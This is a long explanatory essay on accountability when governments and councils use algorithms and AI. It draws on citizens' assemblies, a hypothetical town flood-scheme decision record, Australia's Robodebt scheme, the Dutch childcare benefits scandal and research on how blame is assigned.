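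Some of this disappointment came from the promise itself. Many people heard "without filter" as a promise that the proposals would become law, but a president can submit a proposal unchanged and still cannot make parliament pass it. Parliament was also entitled to amend the bills, since voters had elected its members, unlike the convention's 150 members. The convention may still have achieved more than a report that nobody had promised to follow, though it is hard to know what the climate law would have contained without it.

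A 2019 decree in Belgium's German-speaking community, which has about 80,000 inhabitants, set up a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from former assembly participants. The council chooses topics for citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people, also drawn by lot. Each assembly presents its recommendations to the community's parliament in public. The relevant committee and minister must then say in writing whether and how they will carry out each one, and give reasons for any refusal. A later public meeting reviews progress, and the council keeps track in between.

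Politicians can satisfy this duty with a weak answer, such as that existing policy already covers the point. But the citizens know who must answer and meet them again at the review. In a community this small, they may also meet in the street. A national parliament might find it easier to send a form letter.

### Binding or advisory?

Some people who are dissatisfied with results like France's argue that participants' decisions should be binding. If officials can ignore the outcome, people with little spare time have good reason to stay at home, leaving participation to those who enjoy meetings. A binding result also forces politicians to take the design of the process seriously, because they will have to accept the outcome.

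A referendum can justifiably be binding because every adult has one vote and election law protects the count. A platform usually has neither. Making its outcome binding would give power to the people who chose to take part and to whoever set the question, moderated the statements and picked the scoring rule. For the flood scheme, a binding outcome would probably also be unlawful, because the councillors would have surrendered their discretion.

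Making the count of responses binding would also make fraud more rewarding. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report on a University of Edinburgh study of 118,756 responses to the British government's 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department had identified 76% of them as fraudulent, most of them produced by bots opposing limits on disposable vapes. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If all the fraudulent responses opposed them, a simple count would have shown support of only about 19%. Because the consultation was advisory, officials could remove the fraudulent responses and go ahead. If the count had been binding, those responses would have defeated the plans unless somebody had detected the fraud first.

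Random selection answers much of this objection because bots cannot sign themselves up. But it does not give 150 people the authority of an elected parliament, and whoever picks their experts and frames their question keeps some power.

The evidence against purely advisory results is also strong. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spain and found that proposals were much less likely to survive if they were expensive, challenged existing policy or lacked support inside the local authority. Some of that is good government, because a council should be wary of expensive ideas. But a process that mostly delivers what officials already wanted adds little besides the appearance of consent. The stakes can be high. *Government-Built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult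 sorted the responses to a water review that informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat.

Requiring an elected body to accept each proposal or explain its rejection is a plausible middle course. The body would still make the decision, but it could no longer ignore awkward proposals. This goes further than English law, which does not require a reply to every point. Without limits, the duty would be unmanageable. If Warren County spent half an hour replying to each of its 2,370 popular ideas, the work would take about 1,185 hours.

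The council therefore has to set a threshold in advance, such as majority support in every opinion group. Whether a proposal meets such a threshold depends on how the software groups people, so the council should also reply to proposals that win a simple majority overall. Factual reports need a separate rule. The council should answer a report of an unrecorded flood if it could change the forecast, even if only one person sent it.

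A language model can write a courteous but empty justification for rejecting anything, so the duty to give reasons is worth having only if somebody can send a bad answer back. In Belgium, the citizens' council and the public review come close to doing that. In the town, a committee that includes councillors from the losing side could do the same. Each published reason does give opponents something to attack in court, as lawyers may point out, and this probably leads many councils to say as little as they can. The legal risk is smaller if the council publishes its real reason.

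There is a good case for letting participants decide how to spend small sums. If the council set aside £50,000 for drains and let residents divide it, with one code per household and a published counting rule, a poor result would do limited harm and residents would see their effort produce something. The £10 million scheme is too large and too hard to reverse to be decided this way.

### A decision record for the flood scheme

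The record below shows what the town might publish after its vote. It uses the two original schemes and assumes the councillors valued protecting any home at £20,000 on top of repair costs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Build at Riverside. Full council, 14 May, by 14 votes to 9. |
| Options | Riverside; Mill End; grants to flood-proof homes in both areas. We rejected grants because they would leave the roads unprotected. |
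| Role of the forecasting tool | It informed the decision. R. Sayle, flood engineer, ran this year's version, which the supplier trained on insurance claims. |
| Forecast | Damage prevented over fifty years: £30 million at Riverside, £22 million at Mill End. The plausible range for Mill End is £10 million to £45 million. |
| Chosen weight | On 12 March we voted to count each protected home as £20,000. Riverside (200 homes) then totals £34 million and Mill End (500 homes) £32 million. Mill End would lead at any value above about £26,700. |
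| Other use of AI | A language model sorted the consultation responses. Councillor Rudd asked a chatbot how to vote, and it named Riverside. The auditor has the exchange. |
| What the consultation showed | Of 8,000 responses, 4,700 preferred Riverside, 2,500 preferred Mill End and 800 gave no preference. |
| What it could not show | What share of the town prefers either site, because people chose whether to respond. We may also have missed points that few people made: officials read 200 responses at random and relied on the model for the rest. |
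| Replies to proposals | "Publish all the flood records before the vote": accepted, and published on 2 April. "Protect the uninsured homes first": rejected, because we do not know which homes are uninsured. |
| Reasons | A flood at Riverside would close most of the town's shops, where many people from both areas work. The forecast gives Riverside only a narrow lead, and we did not treat it as decisive. |
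| Dissent | Nine councillors would have protected the larger number of homes. They thought a £2 million lead too small to rely on, given the range for Mill End. |
| Who decided | For: Ashworth, Begum, Carr, Dunne, Fielding, Gill, Holt, Iqbal, Jessop, Lamb, Marsden, Nolan, Pryce, Rudd. Against: Abbott, Crewe, Farah, Haigh, Kaur, Moyes, Osei, Tandy, Webb. |
| Review | 1 October, before we sign the building contract. Councillor Holt, chair of the flood committee, will report on any new evidence. |

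The decision in this record will turn out badly, and a careful reader could have spotted the weak point. The council rejected one proposal because it did not know which homes were uninsured. For the same reason, it could not know how many floods were missing from a forecast built on insurance claims. If someone had drafted the replies a week before the vote, the engineer might have noticed this in time.

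Publication lets any of the 16 residents who wrote about unclaimed floods see that the record does not mention them. They can then write to Councillor Holt before the October review, while the council still has its £10 million, or go to court within the time limit. A review five years later would come after the wall had been built.

The "Reasons" entry is the hardest to write honestly, because 14 people may each have had a different reason. The councillors who voted for Riverside should agree the wording at the meeting, and anyone with a different reason should be able to add it. In McQueen's case, the judges confirmed that a minister may adopt reasons drafted by officials if those reasons truly explain the decision. But the reasons the minister signed also stated that he had considered McQueen's documents, which he had not read. A clerk or a language model can draft the town's record, but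 the councillors should strike out any claim that they read more than they did.

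## Finding who answers when a decision goes wrong

A decision record helps an investigator only if it includes the facts that mattered. In March 2015 Australia's cabinet approved a plan to recover overpaid benefits, later known as Robodebt, based on a proposal that left out the plan's central calculation. The government took more than four years to end the scheme, and the public inquiry into who had known what did not report until July 2023. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 because the state had wrongly driven thousands of families into debt over childcare benefits. Software contributed to both failures, but much of the harm came from how people decided to use its results.

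### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The Royal Commission's overview of Robodebt, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme changed the way these figures were checked. The Department of Human Services, which ran payments, had long compared the two sets of figures, and its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, software sent people requests to explain any difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

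Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. For simplicity, assume that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

Averaged income = 13,000/26 = $500 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $200 a fortnight

Debt = 16 × 200 = $3,200

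With the scheme's 10% penalty, the government would demand $3,520 from someone who owed nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the $13,000 over ten fortnights and found no debt, but employers had to give only the financial year. Her case would have been common. According to Austaxpolicy, almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income in those years, and many people received benefits for only part of a year.

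Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme instead had a net cost of about $565 million, as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

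### Five years of legal warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, objected before the scheme began. The table is based on the Royal Commission's account of the main warnings.

| Date | Warning | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Policy department lawyers say averaging may not fit the law | A February 2015 brief tells the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. The March cabinet proposal says that no new law is needed and omits averaging |
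| December 2016 | Welfare groups and the media report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and say that nothing has changed |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancel debts based only on averaging | The payments department corrects those cases, does not appeal and carries on |
| August 2018 | Outside lawyers' draft advice says the law does not permit averaging | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
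| March to September 2019 | Government solicitors, then the Solicitor-General, say that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops raising such debts in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, came close to stopping the scheme in 2017. He asked whether it was lawful, and the policy department gave him a new opinion, written by one of its own lawyers, that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the payments department had since changed its plan. The Ombudsman examined the software's rules and reported that they accurately reflected the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report against every critic, including a Senate committee.

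An audit of the code alone would probably have passed the scheme too, because the software divided and subtracted correctly. The software did sometimes delete earnings that people had declared, or count them twice when it failed to match an employer's name, but the debts would still have been unlawful if programmers had fixed all of these faults. People had chosen to treat an average as proof, to make recipients find payslips from up to five years earlier, and to leave the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that recipients would have to reply online.

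Automation still mattered because of its scale. The payments department went from checking 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times as many. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) argues that humans decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. Officers working by hand could also have misused averages, but they would have reached far fewer people, and some officers would probably have noticed that the debts were false.

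### Three verdicts on the same minister

The Royal Commission criticised four ministers by name. It found that Morrison knew averaging was part of the plan, had read in February that the law would have to change, and did not ask why the March proposal said otherwise. He had therefore "allowed Cabinet to be misled". It found that Alan Tudge had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. It also found that Christian Porter could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was lawful, and that Stuart Robert had defended it with statistics he knew could not be right. The Commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, head of the payments department, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

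A sealed chapter referred Morrison, Campbell and four other officials to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in the payments department, had intentionally misled the policy department by telling its staff that the revised plan would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct.

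The anti-corruption body's reasons for clearing Morrison show how a cabinet works under pressure. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio that year. The committee that considered them met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and mostly read summaries by the finance department. The heads of both departments had signed the proposal, and ministers treated those signatures as a guarantee. The anti-corruption body added that if Morrison had asked why the legal advice had changed, he would probably have been told that the policy department now understood the plan better, and could reasonably have accepted that answer.

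This last argument seems too generous. If the question had been put in writing, somebody would have had to explain on paper what had changed since February, and a lawyer outside both departments could have checked the explanation. The anti-corruption body itself thinks that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the plan, at least until parliament changed the law. It had stronger grounds for finding no dishonesty, which was the question it had to answer.

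Three months later, Justice Beach called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and an abrogation of ministerial responsibility. The three bodies disagree less than they seem to, because each applied a different test. The Royal Commission considered whether Morrison had done his job as a minister, the anti-corruption body whether he had been dishonest or acted in bad faith, and the court whether a settlement with the government was fair. A politician cleared by one body can truthfully say so, and voters may not notice that it considered a different question from the others.

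### What followed by 2026

The state has paid far more than any individual. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid $112 million in a 2021 settlement. After the Royal Commission, it agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the compensation and that the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment.

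Withnell and Wilson have retired. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because courts cannot use the main admissions witnesses made under its compulsory powers. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission have finished. It quotes Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, calling the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The scheme took $11,500 from her bank account in 2017.

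The reforms have gone furthest inside government. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law go to cabinet with the proposal, and the government has adopted this rule. The commission also recommended a body to audit automated decisions. The government said only that it would consider this, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms improve the protection of individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

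### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and have to show later that they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored claims for the risk of error, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explains that these officials did not learn why a claim had scored highly. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it made the tax authority pay a €2.75 million fine to another part of the state for its use of nationality data.

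The repayments were severe because of both the law and how officials and judges read it. In the 2000s, parliament had passed strict rules that left too little room for individual hardship. The tax authority took them to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full personal contribution had no right to any benefit. A family that had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed proportionate repayment.

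If the model had picked families at random, foreign parents would not have faced extra checks, but the families it picked could still have lost their entire benefit over a small gap in their paperwork. Software had little to do with some of the worst cases. Fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong.

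As in Australia, an official had given a clear warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until late 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

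Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. His party again won the most seats, and a year later he was leading a new government of the same four parties. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law protects the state from prosecution. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that such a scandal could happen again. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and many waited years for a full settlement. In late 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating them.

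The resignation was formally a serious sanction, since the whole cabinet gave up office. But because it applied to every minister equally, the public learned little from it about which of them had ignored a warning. Voters were also judging the handling of the pandemic and many other issues, so the election result did not reflect their views on the scandal alone.

### Whether an algorithm draws blame away from officials

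If the public blames officials less when they follow an algorithm, politicians have a reason to use one to avoid blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), using two survey experiments with three representative American samples. Participants decided how much blame to assign a judge who had agreed or disagreed with advice from an algorithm or another source. Neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the algorithm shifted blame as the researchers had predicted, and blame did not differ significantly between algorithmic and other advice. Participants did assign more blame when they thought the judge had abdicated responsibility by following the algorithm.

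By contrast, a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, published in 2022, found that people who delegated a task to a machine avoided punishment more easily than people who delegated it to another person. The two results may be compatible, because the American judges received advice but still made the decision, whereas the laboratory participants handed the task over. An algorithm may therefore protect people from blame more when it decides than when it recommends. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in their subjects and in the consequences of blame for the person being judged.

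Software can also affect what people are willing to ask for. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in which participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they gave a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People who would not lie themselves may ask for a result that requires lying. A minister who asks for savings and leaves the method to officials is in a similar position, although officials, unlike the machine, can be expected to object.

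### The moral crumple zone

People are sometimes blamed for outcomes they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to do so. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes rather than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

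Experiments on cars suggest that people commonly blame the human more than the machine when both make mistakes. Edmond Awad and colleagues found this in 2020 in cases where a human and an automated system shared control of a car.

In the town, the flood engineer is the most likely crumple zone, because her name is on the forecast. To judge whether blaming her would be fair, an investigator has to ask what she could have changed. If the supplier refused to show her the data and the council gave her two days to prepare the briefing, she controlled very little. The same question can also show that blame is deserved. Withnell and Wilson were officials rather than ministers, but the anti-corruption body found that they had deliberately misled others, which is very different from merely working with a system that fails. Robodebt's frontline staff are a better example of a crumple zone, because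 they had to deal with angry and frightened people under instructions to send them back to the website.

Seniority does not determine who takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. After the controversy over England's 2020 exam grades, the head of the exam regulator resigned while the minister stayed. But a minister can also be blamed for something he could not see because his officials lied to him.

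### What each forum can do

| Forum | What it can do | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Remove representatives | A decision record and a clear public account of the harm | The election comes too early, or turns on other issues |
| Parliamentary committee | Question ministers in public and change the law | Briefings, legal advice and a timeline | Members of the governing party protect ministers, or ministers withhold advice |
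| Court | Cancel a decision or award compensation | The power relied on, the reasons and the evidence in the case | The government settles before a ruling |
| Auditor | Test the tool and trace the money | Code, data, settings, version history and logs | The auditor lacks technical staff or access to the supplier's system |
| Public inquiry | Compel documents and witnesses across government | Emails, drafts and meeting notes | It starts years late and can only recommend |

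Governments can exploit the gaps between the forums that hold them to account. When a recipient challenged a Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019, the payments department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on income averaging. Submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid show that in one case the department used its power to ask an employer for pay records only after the recipient had sued. Suing could therefore correct one person's debt much more easily than it could stop the scheme.

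The Royal Commission did better because it could demand almost everything. The government produced over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence. Beach explains that many of the documents that became public had not come out in the class action the government settled in 2021, and that they provided the basis for a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The second settlement was nearly five times as large as the first, but it also covered more people, so the documents do not account for the whole increase.

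But this inquiry happened only because the 2022 election brought in a government that wanted one. Forums often depend on each other like this. Voters had no way to find out what the 2014 legal advice said until they elected people who were willing to publish it.

Missing documents can prevent any forum from establishing who was responsible. Robodebt officials left critical legal advice in draft, and the government never took delivery of a critical report it had commissioned from the consultancy PwC. The Royal Commission recommended that lawyers finalise a draft within three months or record why not, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the departments under investigation. These clerical rules would make it much harder to claim later that nobody had received a warning.

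If a supplier treats the forecasting model as a trade secret, the town's auditor may see the £30 million and £22 million but not the data behind them. Access to the model is also useless to an auditor who employs accountants but nobody who can run a flood model. The Point describes a Tasmanian case in which planning officials judged a hotel developer's job figures "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot. An auditor has very little to check in such a case unless the officials kept their question, the chatbot's answer and some independent calculation.

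Documents written for officials may not help the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian government's published assessment of a tool that sorts visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The government emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants relied on one another's experiences to guess how officials had reached their decisions. People who cannot tell why they were refused will struggle to bring the right complaint to any forum.

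### Questions for an inquiry into the flood scheme

Suppose the town builds at Riverside, and Mill End then floods, this time because the forecasting model left out surface water (rain that collects on streets before it reaches a river). The supplier states on page 40 of its manual that the model covers only river flooding. An inquiry could ask five questions in this order.

1. Who had the authority to decide? The law and the council's standing orders point to the 23 councillors. The council's present leaders therefore owe Mill End an explanation, whatever the inquiry finds about fault.
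2. Who set the aims? The contract and the committee's instructions should show what the council ordered. If it asked for a forecast of "river flooding", the gap began with the council. If it asked for "flood damage from any cause", the supplier did not deliver what it had promised.
3. Who knew about the omission, and when? The inquiry needs the manual, the notes on each yearly version, and the emails between the supplier and the engineer. It should also look for people who had reason to ask and did not, such as a councillor who had received photographs of flooded streets a long way from the river.
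4. Who could have rejected the advice? The engineer could have refused to present the forecast, and the councillors could have delayed the vote. A councillor who first saw the figures that evening had less chance to object than the chair, who had received them two weeks earlier.
5. Who gave reasons, and were they the real ones? The decision record says that the councillors did not treat the forecast as decisive. Emails from the week before the vote may confirm this or suggest that someone wrote it afterwards to look careful.

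Starting with authority keeps the inquiry from becoming a search for the last person who worked on the software. An investigator who began with the third question would identify the engineer within a day and might look no further.

The inquiry should also rerun the forecast with surface water included, to find out whether the omission made a difference. Suppose the new forecast puts the damage prevented at £32 million for Riverside and £29 million for Mill End. Adding the £20,000 per home that the councillors had chosen brings the totals to £36 million for Riverside and £39 million for Mill End. The omission therefore reversed the order under the council's own values, even though Riverside still leads on damage alone. If three of the 14 councillors would have changed their votes, the omission also changed the decision. Councillors may not be honest in recalling how they would have voted,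 so anything they wrote at the time is better evidence than their answers now.

In this version, the inquiry might find that the supplier disclosed the limit, the engineer read page 40 and told the chair about the limit, and the chair left it out of the briefing. The chair would deserve most of the blame. The engineer would deserve some if she saw the briefing and said nothing, and the other councillors would deserve a little if nobody asked what kinds of flood the model covered. If the supplier had hidden the limit, most of the blame would move to the supplier. In both cases, the council would still have to decide what to do for Mill End.

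### Should a minister answer for everything?

A simpler rule would make the minister, or the council's leader, answer for every failure regardless of what they knew. It has a long history in parliamentary government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the principle behind it requires at least one elected person to answer to parliament for each government decision, even without personal fault. The rule removes the problem of many hands, because parliament always knows whom to call. It also gives ministers a reason to ask questions, since ignorance does not protect them. Albania's decree on Diella, which made the prime minister directly responsible for the system, has the same advantage.

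The rule works well for explanation and repair. A minister who knew nothing about a false debt can still find out what happened, tell parliament, refund the money and change the procedure. Nobody else has both the power to do these things and a duty to answer to parliament for them.

Removing ministers for their department's failures, whether or not they knew about them, is a poor way to assign blame. Ministers who investigate a problem early gain little over those who hope it stays hidden until they have moved to another post. Removing the minister can also make an inquiry seem unnecessary, while an official who lied keeps working. If parliaments applied the rule strictly, few ministers in a large department would last a year, so in practice they apply it when a minister is already unpopular.

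Blame should depend on what ministers knew, what they should have asked, and whether they made it hard for anyone to tell them. The last is easy to overlook because a minister can discourage bad news without giving an improper order. The Royal Commission found that Morrison's public promise to be a "strong welfare cop" helped create an atmosphere in which officials felt pressure to find savings. The anti-corruption body found no evidence that he had told anyone to avoid changing the law, but it did find that unrealistic deadlines and a senior official's pressure on staff contributed to Withnell's conduct.

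The questions ministers should have asked also depend on what their officials gave them. Now that legal advice has to accompany a proposal to Australia's cabinet, a minister who approves an unlawful scheme will find it harder to plead ignorance. The town could similarly require the supplier to list, on the first page of every forecast, the kinds of flood that the model leaves out. A councillor who then voted without asking about surface water would have been careless, but she would have a fair excuse if the omission were mentioned only on page 40 of a manual that nobody gave her.
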